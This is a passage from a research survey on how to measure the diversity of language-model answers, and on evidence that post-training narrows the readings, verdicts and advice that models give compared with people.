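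*Entailment-based diversity* uses contradictions instead of distances. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, compare every pair of answers in both directions and add up

E = Σ sᵢⱼ, for i ≠ j

where sᵢⱼ is 1 for a contradiction, −1 if one answer entails the other and 0 if neither holds. Suppose that different verdicts always contradict each other and matching ones always entail each other. The base model's answers then produce 254 contradictions and 126 entailments, for a score of 128, and the tuned model's score is −124. But a user can tell the wife *and* speak to the doctor. If the classifier sees no contradiction there, the base model's score drops to 108, though it still gives four verdicts.

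In one test of this measure, crowdworkers wrote sets of replies in varied wording and were told to make the meanings either similar or different. The entailment score correlated at 0.59 with the intended diversity of meaning, matching the best embedding measure, while a count of distinct word sequences reached only 0.34. When a model wrote the replies and temperature controlled the variety, the word-sequence count correlated better with temperature than the entailment score did (0.89 against 0.58). Such counts can evidently track temperature well even when they track meaning poorly. Contradictions can also come from an incoherent model. Karouzos and colleagues found many among one model's answers on contested topics, and couldn't tell whether they reflected several stances or incoherence.

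### Coverage and steerability

*Coverage within an answer* needs a separate calculation:

coverage = defensible readings the answer presents ÷ all defensible readings on the list

The researcher averages this over the K answers. Every answer in the example gives one verdict out of four, so average coverage is 0.25 both before and after tuning, even though two verdicts have disappeared from the sample. If each verdict is weighted by its popularity, coverage rises from 0.33 to 0.38, because the tuned model gives the most popular verdict more often. Pooling all twenty answers shows the loss, because together they cover all four verdicts before tuning and only two after.

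*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) makes a related distinction for video comments, measuring separately how much generated comments vary and how much of the human discussion of the same video they capture. Comments could vary widely and still miss what people talked about. Coverage also has a weakness, because an answer that dismisses a view in half a sentence still counts as covering it. A stricter test, similar to Stray's rule for political answers, is whether people who hold the view accept the answer's description of it.

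To measure *steerability*, the researcher requests each reading several times and records how often the model gives it faithfully:

steerability = average, over all readings, of faithful answers ÷ requests

Suppose the tuned model is asked ten times to argue for each verdict. It does so faithfully all ten times for telling the wife and for pressing the brother, nine times for keeping the secret, and three times for speaking to the doctor. Its steerability, the average of these rates, is 0.80. Results for each reading should be reported with the average, which doesn't show that the model usually fails to argue for speaking to the doctor.

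In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) test steering with examples instead of requests. They give a model a description and, for instance, several of one person's earlier answers, then record the probability p that the model assigns to that person's next answer. The score is the loss, −ln p, so lower is better. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. This test can detect small shifts that never appear in a sampled answer. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it measures only how well the model predicts a person's verdict, not how well it can argue for that verdict.

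### How the numbers can mislead

In Olmo 3, wording grew more varied while meaning narrowed, so using one kind of measure in place of another is risky. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares diversity scores from a model judge, embeddings and short word sequences, and finds correlations of only 0.55 to 0.67. The word-sequence scores were already close to their maximum when the judge gave 2 or 3 out of 5, so they could barely distinguish moderate from high diversity.

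**Errors can be counted as diversity.** Suppose three of the base model's ten "tell his wife" answers had instead been off-topic, and a careless sorter had counted each as a new reading. The effective number before tuning would be 5.0 instead of 3.13, and tuning would seem to have removed two-thirds of the range. NoveltyBench shows how this can happen in practice. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most distinct answers of the twenty models tested, 6.74 out of 10. Its utility was 2.81, while GPT-4o's was 3.27 with only 2.88 distinct answers.

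The remedy is to set invalid answers aside and report how many there were. *Spectrum Tuning* does this for tasks where a program can check validity, reporting how many of 100 answers are valid and how many of those are distinct. For dilemmas, people have to judge whether answers are valid, and they may find it hard to rate diversity separately from quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that its human raters may have given sets of weak stories low marks for diversity even when the stories differed.

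**Judges that miss or invent readings.** A judge might treat pressing the brother as a version of telling his wife, since she finds out either way. The effective numbers would then be 1.85 before tuning and 1.00 after. A judge can also split one reading in two. When Hoche and colleagues gave entailment classifiers pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, the average similarity score was only 0.29. Such splits can bias a comparison if tuning makes answers longer or more uniform in length. People should therefore sort a sample of answers from both models. The researcher should report the judge's errors for each reading, because high overall accuracy can hide a rare reading that the judge always misses.

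**Prompt format.** A chat model is built to take a marked user turn, while a base model may need labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:". A difference in their results can therefore come from the format as well as the training. Sorensen, Newman and their coauthors tested each tuned model with the base model's format and two chat formats, and reported the best result.

The content of the prompt also affects the results. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to write out the probabilities of travel destinations. Changing details such as the traveller's background or the season shifted the distributions by 0.13 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 means identical. These shifts were smaller than the differences between Llama models of different sizes, 0.36 to 0.50, but still large enough to matter. A finding about the brother's secret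 should hold across several versions of the question before anyone attributes it to tuning.

Small samples can miss uncommon readings. If a model gives a reading with probability q, the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so twenty draws miss a 5% reading 36% of the time. A researcher needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of seeing that reading, and 299 for a 1% reading. Zero appearances in twenty draws are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The tuned model might still recommend the doctor 10% of the time, as often as people do, and twenty draws would miss this 12% of the time.

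The evidence that tuning removed the two rarer verdicts is also weaker than it looks. Together they appeared in four of the forty answers, all from before tuning. If tuning had made no difference, all four would still fall in the base model's half about 5% of the time by chance. The pattern is suggestive, but one prompt is not enough to support a conclusion.

Small samples also bias entropy downward, because readings that didn't turn up contribute nothing. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a correction from ecology that uses the number of readings seen exactly once. Many such readings suggest that others remain unseen. With ten draws, the correction brought the estimate closer to the entropy from 100 draws in all twenty combinations of model and question set. Here it raises the effective number before tuning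 from 3.13 to 3.44. After tuning, no verdict appeared just once, so the correction raises the number only from 1.65 to 1.66 and does least where a loss is most likely to go unnoticed.

The bootstrap, a common way to get error bars, draws repeatedly from the sample with replacement. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) rejects it because the resulting duplicates make diversity look lower than it is. Of its alternatives, leaving out one site at a time gave a 95% range of 9.1 to 15.0 for the effective number of designs among 73 websites, while drawing subsets of 66 gave 11.0 to 12.8. Huang and colleagues also draw subsets without repeats, and warn that the error bar shrinks to zero as the subset nears the size of the full sample, even if the estimate has not settled. Using hundreds of prompts gives a more precise average, but twenty draws per prompt will still tend to miss the rare readings on each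 one.

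## Comparing models with people on ambiguous texts, moral dilemmas and open questions

Most studies that compare models with people test only finished assistants. Without a base model for comparison, they can show that an assistant gives a narrower range of answers than people do, but not that training narrowed it. Few studies compare training methods, and those mostly measure something other than how much answers vary across samples. What people would say is often uncertain too, because the human baseline may be one expert's ideal answer, the comments on a Reddit forum or a page of search results.

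### Ambiguous texts

In an early test, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences from AmbiEnt, their 2023 test set of 1,645 examples. Crowdworkers judged 32% of GPT-4's explanations correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mostly useful as a baseline for later models.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a broader set of 236 questions about language, logic and literature. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each. Human experts then scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for how fully and accurately it covered the ideal answer.

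In one question, a speaker says there is a ton of backstory and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." The reply could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer had to explain both meanings to get full credit. DeepSeek R1 answered that the listener did not want to hear the backstory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered that the listener was eager to hear it and mentioned the other meaning of "drop" only to dismiss it. A user who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that another capable model had given the opposite interpretation.

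The exam included two base models, which scored far below the assistants built from them. These are the human experts' scores, as a percentage of the maximum, on the 222 questions that Foster and colleagues used for comparisons:

| Family | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | Base | 2.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Instruct | 34.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Reasoning | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek | V3 Base | 2.7% |
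| DeepSeek | V3 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 49.1% |

Post-training evidently made these models much better at explaining readings. But the scores measure how well a single answer covers the possible readings, not how much the readings vary across samples. A base model that continued the exchange about the lore as if the listener were eager in half its samples and bored in the other half would probably score zero, because it never explains either reading. The gain from post-training fits Lake and colleagues' finding that a chat model presented both sides of controversial questions more often than its base model did.

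The base models were also at a disadvantage because they had shorter output limits than the assistants and saw each question without worked examples, which can show a base model what kind of answer is wanted. The Ministral base model left 22 questions blank, but this explains little of the gap, since both base models still scored only 2.9% on the questions that every model answered. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training is necessary for expert analysis of language. Their test supports the narrower conclusion that base models rarely produce such an analysis from a question alone. They might have done so more often with worked examples.

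Even the assistants often missed readings. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 72.3% overall, but the average for all 17 models on literary analysis was 35.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol graded a second set of answers, to reworded questions, and gave the literary ones 83.7% for relevance but 27.6% for covering what the experts wanted. The human experts gave all 17 models zero on a question about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot, because none adequately explained the parody. Sol, which also took the exam, treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. Safety training seems to have made Sol favour this reading, but we can't check without a base version of the model.

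No group of people took the exam, so the 35.1% figure reflects a comparison with the experts' ideal answers, not with what readers would typically write. Many readers might also miss one meaning of "Drop the lore man." About 50 of the ideal answers are only examples of correct answers, which left the graders more room for judgment.

Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested both models and people in *KRISTEVA*. They turned 49 student essays on literary passages into 1,331 multiple-choice questions about style, context and interpretation. Models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, and three experienced readers scored between 61.5% and 74.7%. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations are more or less reasonable rather than right or wrong, but each question has only one answer that counts as correct. A model could score 100% by always choosing the most reasonable reading, so the test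 measures the quality of a model's judgment but not the range of interpretations it can offer.

### Predicting how people will disagree

A model that gives one reading of a text may still be able to predict that people would disagree about it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to estimate what share of human annotators would apply a label to a text. The labels concerned hate speech, positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. The paper compared ordinary assistants trained with RLHF with reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series, pairing models that shared a base. The R1 series is built around reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

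On the texts that divided annotators most, the reasoning models won only 18% of the comparisons. Without worked examples in the prompt, their estimates missed the true share by an average of 25 percentage points across the five datasets. The ordinary assistants missed by 21 points when told to reason step by step and by 26 when they answered immediately, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer did not significantly improve their results on these texts.

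Ni and colleagues then read the answers to 40 texts on which DeepSeek's reasoning model and ordinary assistant made different predictions. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary assistant considered how people from different backgrounds might react. They suggest that training on mathematics and code, where there is one right answer, teaches a model to look for the part of a prompt that seems objective.

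All of these errors are large. The researchers chose texts on which between a third and a half of annotators took the minority view, so guessing 50% every time would never miss by more than 17 points. The researchers did not tell the models that the texts were contested, but recognizing contested texts is much of the task. ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on annotators' labels, beat the best large model on four of the five sets of contested texts, so the texts evidently contain clues to disagreement that the large models do not use.

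Because the paired models share a base, this study provides more evidence about the effects of training than most others. But it covers training on checkable tasks, and without base models in the comparison, it can't show what preference tuning does. The smaller R1 models were also trained to imitate answers from the full-size R1, rather than with the reinforcement learning used on R1 itself.

A model can also predict disagreement that barely appears in its own repeated answers. The researchers estimated disagreement in two ways, by asking the model for a percentage and by sampling ten answers and counting the labels. On the contested texts, the percentage was closer to the annotators in 98% of comparisons.

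### Moral dilemmas

In one experiment from *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and six models could buy a battery for $12.50 from a shop that sells its customers' data, or for $15.00 from one that doesn't. 70% of people chose the more private shop, while every model chose it every time. The effective number of choices was 1.84 for people and 1 for each model.

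The models always took the majority's side in that case, but not in every case. When asked to divide ten students into two study groups, people generally mixed strong and weak students. Of the six models, only GPT-4o did the same, while the other five usually separated them.

Real dilemmas have more detail and more than two possible answers. The largest comparison still reduces each judgment to "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but it keeps the reasons people gave. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from models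 and people.

At temperature 1, the average gap between a model and the commenters ranged from 23 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 to 34 for DBRX. A panel that combined the answers of several models did slightly better, at 22. Giving the models an age and gender drawn from the forum's users didn't improve on the best plain prompts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 widened GPT-4o-mini's gap from 25 points to 34, so part of the gap comes from sampling settings and not only from training.

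The gap also grew as agreement among the commenters fell. When at least 90% of the commenters gave the same verdict, the models nearly matched them. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models differed from the commenters by about 34 points and often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable."

Some of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always answers "acceptable" is off by 5 points when 95% of people call an act acceptable, and by 45 points when 55% do. Any model with a fixed verdict would look worse on contested dilemmas, however good its reasoning about them. A gap of 34 points means that the GPT models' verdicts did vary on some of these dilemmas, but much less than the commenters' did. Chance also adds to the gap, since two groups of 32 judgments from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average.

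The reasons models gave for their verdicts drew on a narrower range of values than the commenters' reasons did. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to identify the values in each explanation, then sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the commenters'. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of the commenters'. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so the models mostly raised considerations that people also find important, but they seldom raised others.

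Those totals pool all the dilemmas and compare ten models with a large crowd in which each person has their own concerns and vocabulary. The difference within a single dilemma was smaller. On a scale where 1 means the values are spread as evenly as possible, the commenters averaged 0.57 and the models 0.46. Prompting can also widen the models' range somewhat. Dynamic Moral Profiling, which adds values sampled from human explanations to the prompt, reduced the share of the top ten values to 51.3%.

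The results from the Reddit sample may not apply to people in general. The forum has over 22 million subscribers, but its commenters enjoy judging strangers' conflicts in public. They choose which posts to answer and can read other replies before writing their own. The forum's question of who was in the wrong also encourages a verdict even from someone who would normally see both sides. A representative survey might find more disagreement on some dilemmas and less on others.

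The models also read different text from the commenters. To keep models from recalling posts they had seen in training, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that it never recognized as coming from the forum. A retelling may leave out the detail that divided the commenters. The prompt also told each model to act as an "impartial moral evaluator," which no commenter was told to do. This instruction may explain some of the models' uniformity.

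All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a base model. The study is good evidence that these assistants gave a narrower range of verdicts and reasons than this forum's commenters, but it doesn't show whether a base model would have come closer to the commenters' range.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared relationship advice from four models with Reddit's top comments and found that they diverged most where the community agreed most. On those posts, the top comments leaned heavily toward ending the relationship, with a "leave ratio" of 0.87. The ratio was 0.57 for Gemini, 0.56 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.34 for Ministral. The models often identified the same problems as the commenters but avoided telling the person what to do.

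The results are compatible because the two studies used different questions. Judging whether an act was acceptable is less risky than telling a stranger to leave a partner, so caution could make a model firm on the first question and hesitant on the second. The human references also differ, because votes favour forceful answers and top comments are therefore not typical of all direct replies. If the forum is too quick to recommend a breakup, the models' hesitation might even be better than matching the human reference.

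### Personal advice

People who ask for advice need more than a verdict, and different situations call for different kinds of reply. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared highly rated Reddit replies with those of three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 1,280 situations from 14 kinds of advice forum. A language model sorted each reply into one of five approaches, which the researchers call personas:

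- *Healer* supports the person and helps them make their own decision.
- *Stoic* challenges the person constructively.
- *Technician* gives neutral, practical help.
- *Enabler* comforts the person but accepts their claims uncritically or takes the decision out of their hands.
- *Doomer* is harsh and offers no way forward.

The Healer approach accounted for 91.3% to 99.8% of each model's replies, compared with 46.2% of human replies. The effective number of approaches was 1.01 to 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people. With other judge models, the gaps differed in size but not in direction. The three models are newer than those in the Moral Dilemma Dataset study, so assistants' narrow range of advice was not limited to the 2024 generation.

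Replies that take the same approach can still interpret a dilemma differently, however. A warm, supportive reply to the user whose brother has stopped his heart medication could recommend telling the brother's wife, keeping the secret or speaking to his doctor. Kumar and colleagues also calculated the effective number across 1,280 different situations, not across repeated answers to one. Their result shows that the models responded in the same manner to nearly everyone, including people whom human advisers would have challenged. It doesn't show how many different verdicts the models would give on a particular dilemma.

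Comparing the three commercial models can't establish a cause. But Kumar and colleagues also examined released checkpoints of Olmo 3 and found a higher share of Healer replies after post-training than in the base model.

Their next experiment shows why matching the human range can be a poor goal. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant to imitate the Reddit replies in three ways. The effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, close to the human figure of 4.08 for those situations. But much of the added variety was unhelpful. Where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitations were cynical instead. The researchers then showed replies to 178 people with experience of giving advice, without saying where each reply came from. These raters placed an imitation model above the original assistant in only about a quarter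 of their rankings, both when judging what the advice seeker would want now and when judging what would help in the longer term.

A gentler method, which trained the assistant on its own replies, did better. The researchers selected the replies whose approach was closest to the human one, trained the assistant on them, and then used reinforcement learning to improve reply quality. In a second study, 159 raters ranked the resulting model above the original 56.3% of the time for expected longer-term help, but were evenly divided on which one the advice seeker would prefer immediately. They also rated the new model's replies as slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the model judges had predicted less harm. Neither study followed people who received the advice.

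The original assistant may have had some of the information it needed to vary its approach. A simple classifier applied to its internal activity before it replied identified 75% of the situations that called for constructive challenge, while the assistant itself responded with constructive challenge in only 5% of them. This doesn't prove that the assistant had worked out what was needed, because much of the information was already in how people described their problems. Across all three constructive approaches, the classifier was right 65.4% of the time, and a classifier given only the model's initial encoding of the words was right 59.9% of the time.

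### Open questions

Open questions have so many possible answers that researchers usually compare the answers with each other instead of with a list. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and drew 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. They discuss 25 of the models in detail. A sampling setting excluded the least likely tokens, which may have removed some unusual answers.

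One model's answers to the same request were usually very similar, with an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." If models from different companies give similar answers, a user may not get a second opinion by asking another assistant.

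Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, score between 0.1 and 0.2, which they describe as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief.

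| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by grouping embeddings | 61% | 32% |

The figures in the first row come from a sampling method meant to increase variety. More than half of the pairs with different ideas pass the 0.7 threshold, so it can't distinguish a repeated idea from a new one. At 0.8, the original pairs pass two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The models do repeat themselves, but the similarity scores alone overstate how much.

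The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the answers formed two clusters in a two-dimensional plot, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver." Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from the models Jiang and colleagues had used. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, a river appeared in 80.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore interpret the answers as one dominant idea with many rare alternatives, rather than two clusters.

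That correction makes the answers look more concentrated in one respect. Among the new answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common clusters would give. But the rare alternatives matter in practice, because a user may be able to bring them out by asking again or changing the prompt. Time is also an extreme example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

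Neither study shows what people would have written. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a crowd might choose that comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers to find out, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models and discarded them. The same problem could affect any recent human reference data collected online, including Reddit comments from 2024. If people paste in answers from assistants, the range of "human" answers shrinks toward the models' range and the gap looks smaller than it is.

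These results also provide little direct evidence about interpretation. Creative writing made up 58% of the requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, and analytical or interpretive questions made up about 23%, with some requests counted in both groups. Writing a motto is a different task from interpreting a text, and two essays that disagree about the same poem may have very similar embeddings.

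Jiang and colleagues collected human judgments of the models' answers, with 25 people rating each one. The raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models and other automatic judges matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Such a reward model might push an assistant toward one of several equally good answers, but the researchers did not train a model to test that. They do not settle why different models give similar answers, but mention shared data and training on other models' text as possible causes.

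### Models compared with a web search

Models' answers to open questions can also be compared with web pages. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and K-pop, using 200 different requests for each topic. Software divided the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. After adjusting for how completely each sample represented its source, the researchers calculated the effective number of claims per topic with the same formula as for the effective number of readings.

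No model was as varied as the top 40 pages from a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the search pages averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but 2,621 is 15.7% below 3,110. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers sampled the web less completely than they sampled the models.

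Typical models were much further behind. They averaged about 940 effective claims from memory alone, and giving them search results added about 660. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, possibly because large models memorize more and return to the same material. A larger model could therefore be both more accurate and less varied, but the researchers did not check whether the claims were true.

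Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about country-specific topics with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five of the eight countries, and did not match the local version significantly better for any country. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the result describes what an English-speaking user would get. It still shows that models can make a large number of claims but select them one-sidedly.

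The number of claims is also only loosely related to the number of interpretations. A model can add dozens of facts about the fall of the Berlin Wall without adding a second view of why it fell, and 40 pages by different authors will contain more details than one model's answers. The search baseline is useful for comparing how much information each source offers. For contested questions, researchers would need to sort the claims by the position they support.

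The most encouraging result is that the variety of claims rose between the models of late 2022 and those of 2025 in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Developers were using far more post-training data by the end of that period, so the rise is evidence that more post-training doesn't always reduce variety. It doesn't show that post-training caused the improvement, because developers also changed the data and methods they used to build the base models.

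## Finding which training stage narrowed the range

Finding the training stage that narrowed a model's answers requires *checkpoints*, copies of the model that its developers saved after each stage. Comparing only the finished assistant with people can't show when the narrowing happened. Researchers give every checkpoint the same prompts, sample the same number of answers at the same temperature, and see where the variety drops. They then estimate how much of the drop comes from losing bad answers and how much from losing good ones.

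Few models allow this test, because most developers don't release the intermediate checkpoints, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* notes. Even when they do, the prompts may differ slightly between checkpoints. In a test of four OLMo 2 checkpoints, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) gives the base model the bare prompt and the others the same prompt inside a chat template, which marks the user's turn. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Yun and colleagues that links such templates to a loss of diversity. The template usually first appears with supervised fine-tuning, so the measured effect of that stage may be too large. Measurements of preference tuning don't have this problem, because the template is the same before and after it.

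Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced. A small loss during preference tuning could mean that the method removes little variety, or that fine-tuning had already removed most of it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning followed by either DPO or reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning followed by both, in either order. The study measures which of two groups' values a model favours, not how many readings it gives, but the same design would work for readings.

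### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an early controlled comparison of RLHF with the stage before it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. They then trained a copy of that model with RLHF, using a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

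The RLHF summaries were much more alike, both in wording and by embedding distance, although GPT-4 judged them better. The entailment measure, which counts contradictions, showed no meaningful difference. A good summary means roughly what the post means, so the RLHF model's summaries may have become more uniform in which details they include without losing any interpretation.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone could make summaries of different posts more alike. They left the fine-tuned model unchanged, drew 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to pick the best. Across posts, the picked summaries were at least as varied in wording and embedding distance as the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones, while the RLHF summaries were slightly less varied. Selection by the reward model therefore doesn't explain this loss, which suggests that the training process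 caused it.

When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty's coefficient λ from 0.01 to 1.0, the summaries of each post became less varied and generally worse. This is their most surprising result, because a larger λ should hold the model closer to the more varied fine-tuned version. It is also evidence against the suggestion in Conjecture's 2023 post that the KL penalty had preserved variety in text-davinci-003.

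The main diversity results don't include the base model, so they can't show whether supervised fine-tuning had already reduced diversity more than RLHF did. They also cover only summaries. In initial experiments with general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference between the two versions, and suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. Which stage appears responsible may also depend on the measure used. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety in a model's next-token predictions from the variety in its finished answers, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

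### Populations of simulated people

A model's answers can vary at random without representing different points of view. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested for this difference in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. In an earlier experiment, people chose a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk", and later chose again. A person's two choices for a word were usually closer to each other than to other people's choices. Murthy and colleagues had each model simulate 150 people, either by raising the temperature or by describing a different person in each prompt, and looked for the same pattern. If every simulated person varies in the same way, the differences between their answers are just noise.

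No model reached the human score, and preference-tuned models generally scored the same as their counterparts without that tuning, or lower. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The researchers used these judgments to estimate the chance that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, this chance averaged 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference tuning lowered it by about 8 percentage points in the models, except in the Gemma models. Unlike people, the models showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that alignment training may target political concepts in particular.

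The paper's "non-aligned" and "aligned" groups do not correspond to base models and assistants. Only one of the five pairs included a base model, Llama 2, and the researchers dropped its results from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. In two other pairs, different developers had trained the two models, so their fine-tuning data probably differed too. One of the "non-aligned" models, Openchat, had already gone through a form of reinforcement learning. The results fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that preference tuning narrows a model's range more than supervised fine-tuning alone does, but can't establish it.

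### Three training lines from one base model

The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of stages. Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from three lines of training that began with the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The study tests 13 of these checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and value-laden questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. Using this temperature instead of the base model's recommended setting reduced the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average, a small loss compared with those from training.

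The *reasoning line* writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The *instruct line* answers directly. It starts from the reasoning line's fine-tuned model and goes through a second round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO.

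This table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance was left after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| After this stage | Reasoning line | Instruct line |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 38% | 34% |

In the reasoning line, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and preference tuning removed only another 4%. In the instruct line, the figures were 38% and 23%. Because these are all shares of the base model's diversity, they understate the effect of later stages, which have less to remove. Preference tuning removed about a tenth of the diversity remaining in the reasoning line and more than a third of that in the instruct line.

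The instruct line's 38% also obscures an increase in diversity. Its second round of fine-tuning started from a model that had kept 38% of the base model's diversity and raised that to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the model in the first round and widened it in the second, so the method alone can't explain the result. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the model copied two teachers in the first round and many in the second. They acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model might widen it regardless of the data. They did not fine-tune the base model directly on the broader data, which would have separated the two explanations.

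*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) provides some evidence that training data affects a model's range. Fine-tuning a model on essay feedback written by humans increased the variety of its teaching approaches, though its vocabulary became more repetitive. It also used questions more often than the human writers did, in 41.5% of its comments compared with 27% of theirs.

The third line kept about 93% of the base model's diversity, but its models also mostly stayed close to the base model in quality. A model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. On grade-school mathematics they got 50% to 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the reasoning line. The diversity result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. The models' rewards also came from programs, not human preferences, so we can't infer from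 this line what preference tuning would do to a base model.

### Losses on value-laden prompts

The averages conceal large differences between tasks, and the prompts most relevant to readings don't follow the general pattern. These are the losses at the first two stages, as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance:

| Task | Reasoning: fine-tuning | Reasoning: DPO | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: DPO |
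|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden questions (PRISM) | 75 | 3 | 65 | 11 |
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | 52 | 2 | 61 | 2 |
| Story writing (WritingPrompts) | 56 | 6 | 49 | 9 |
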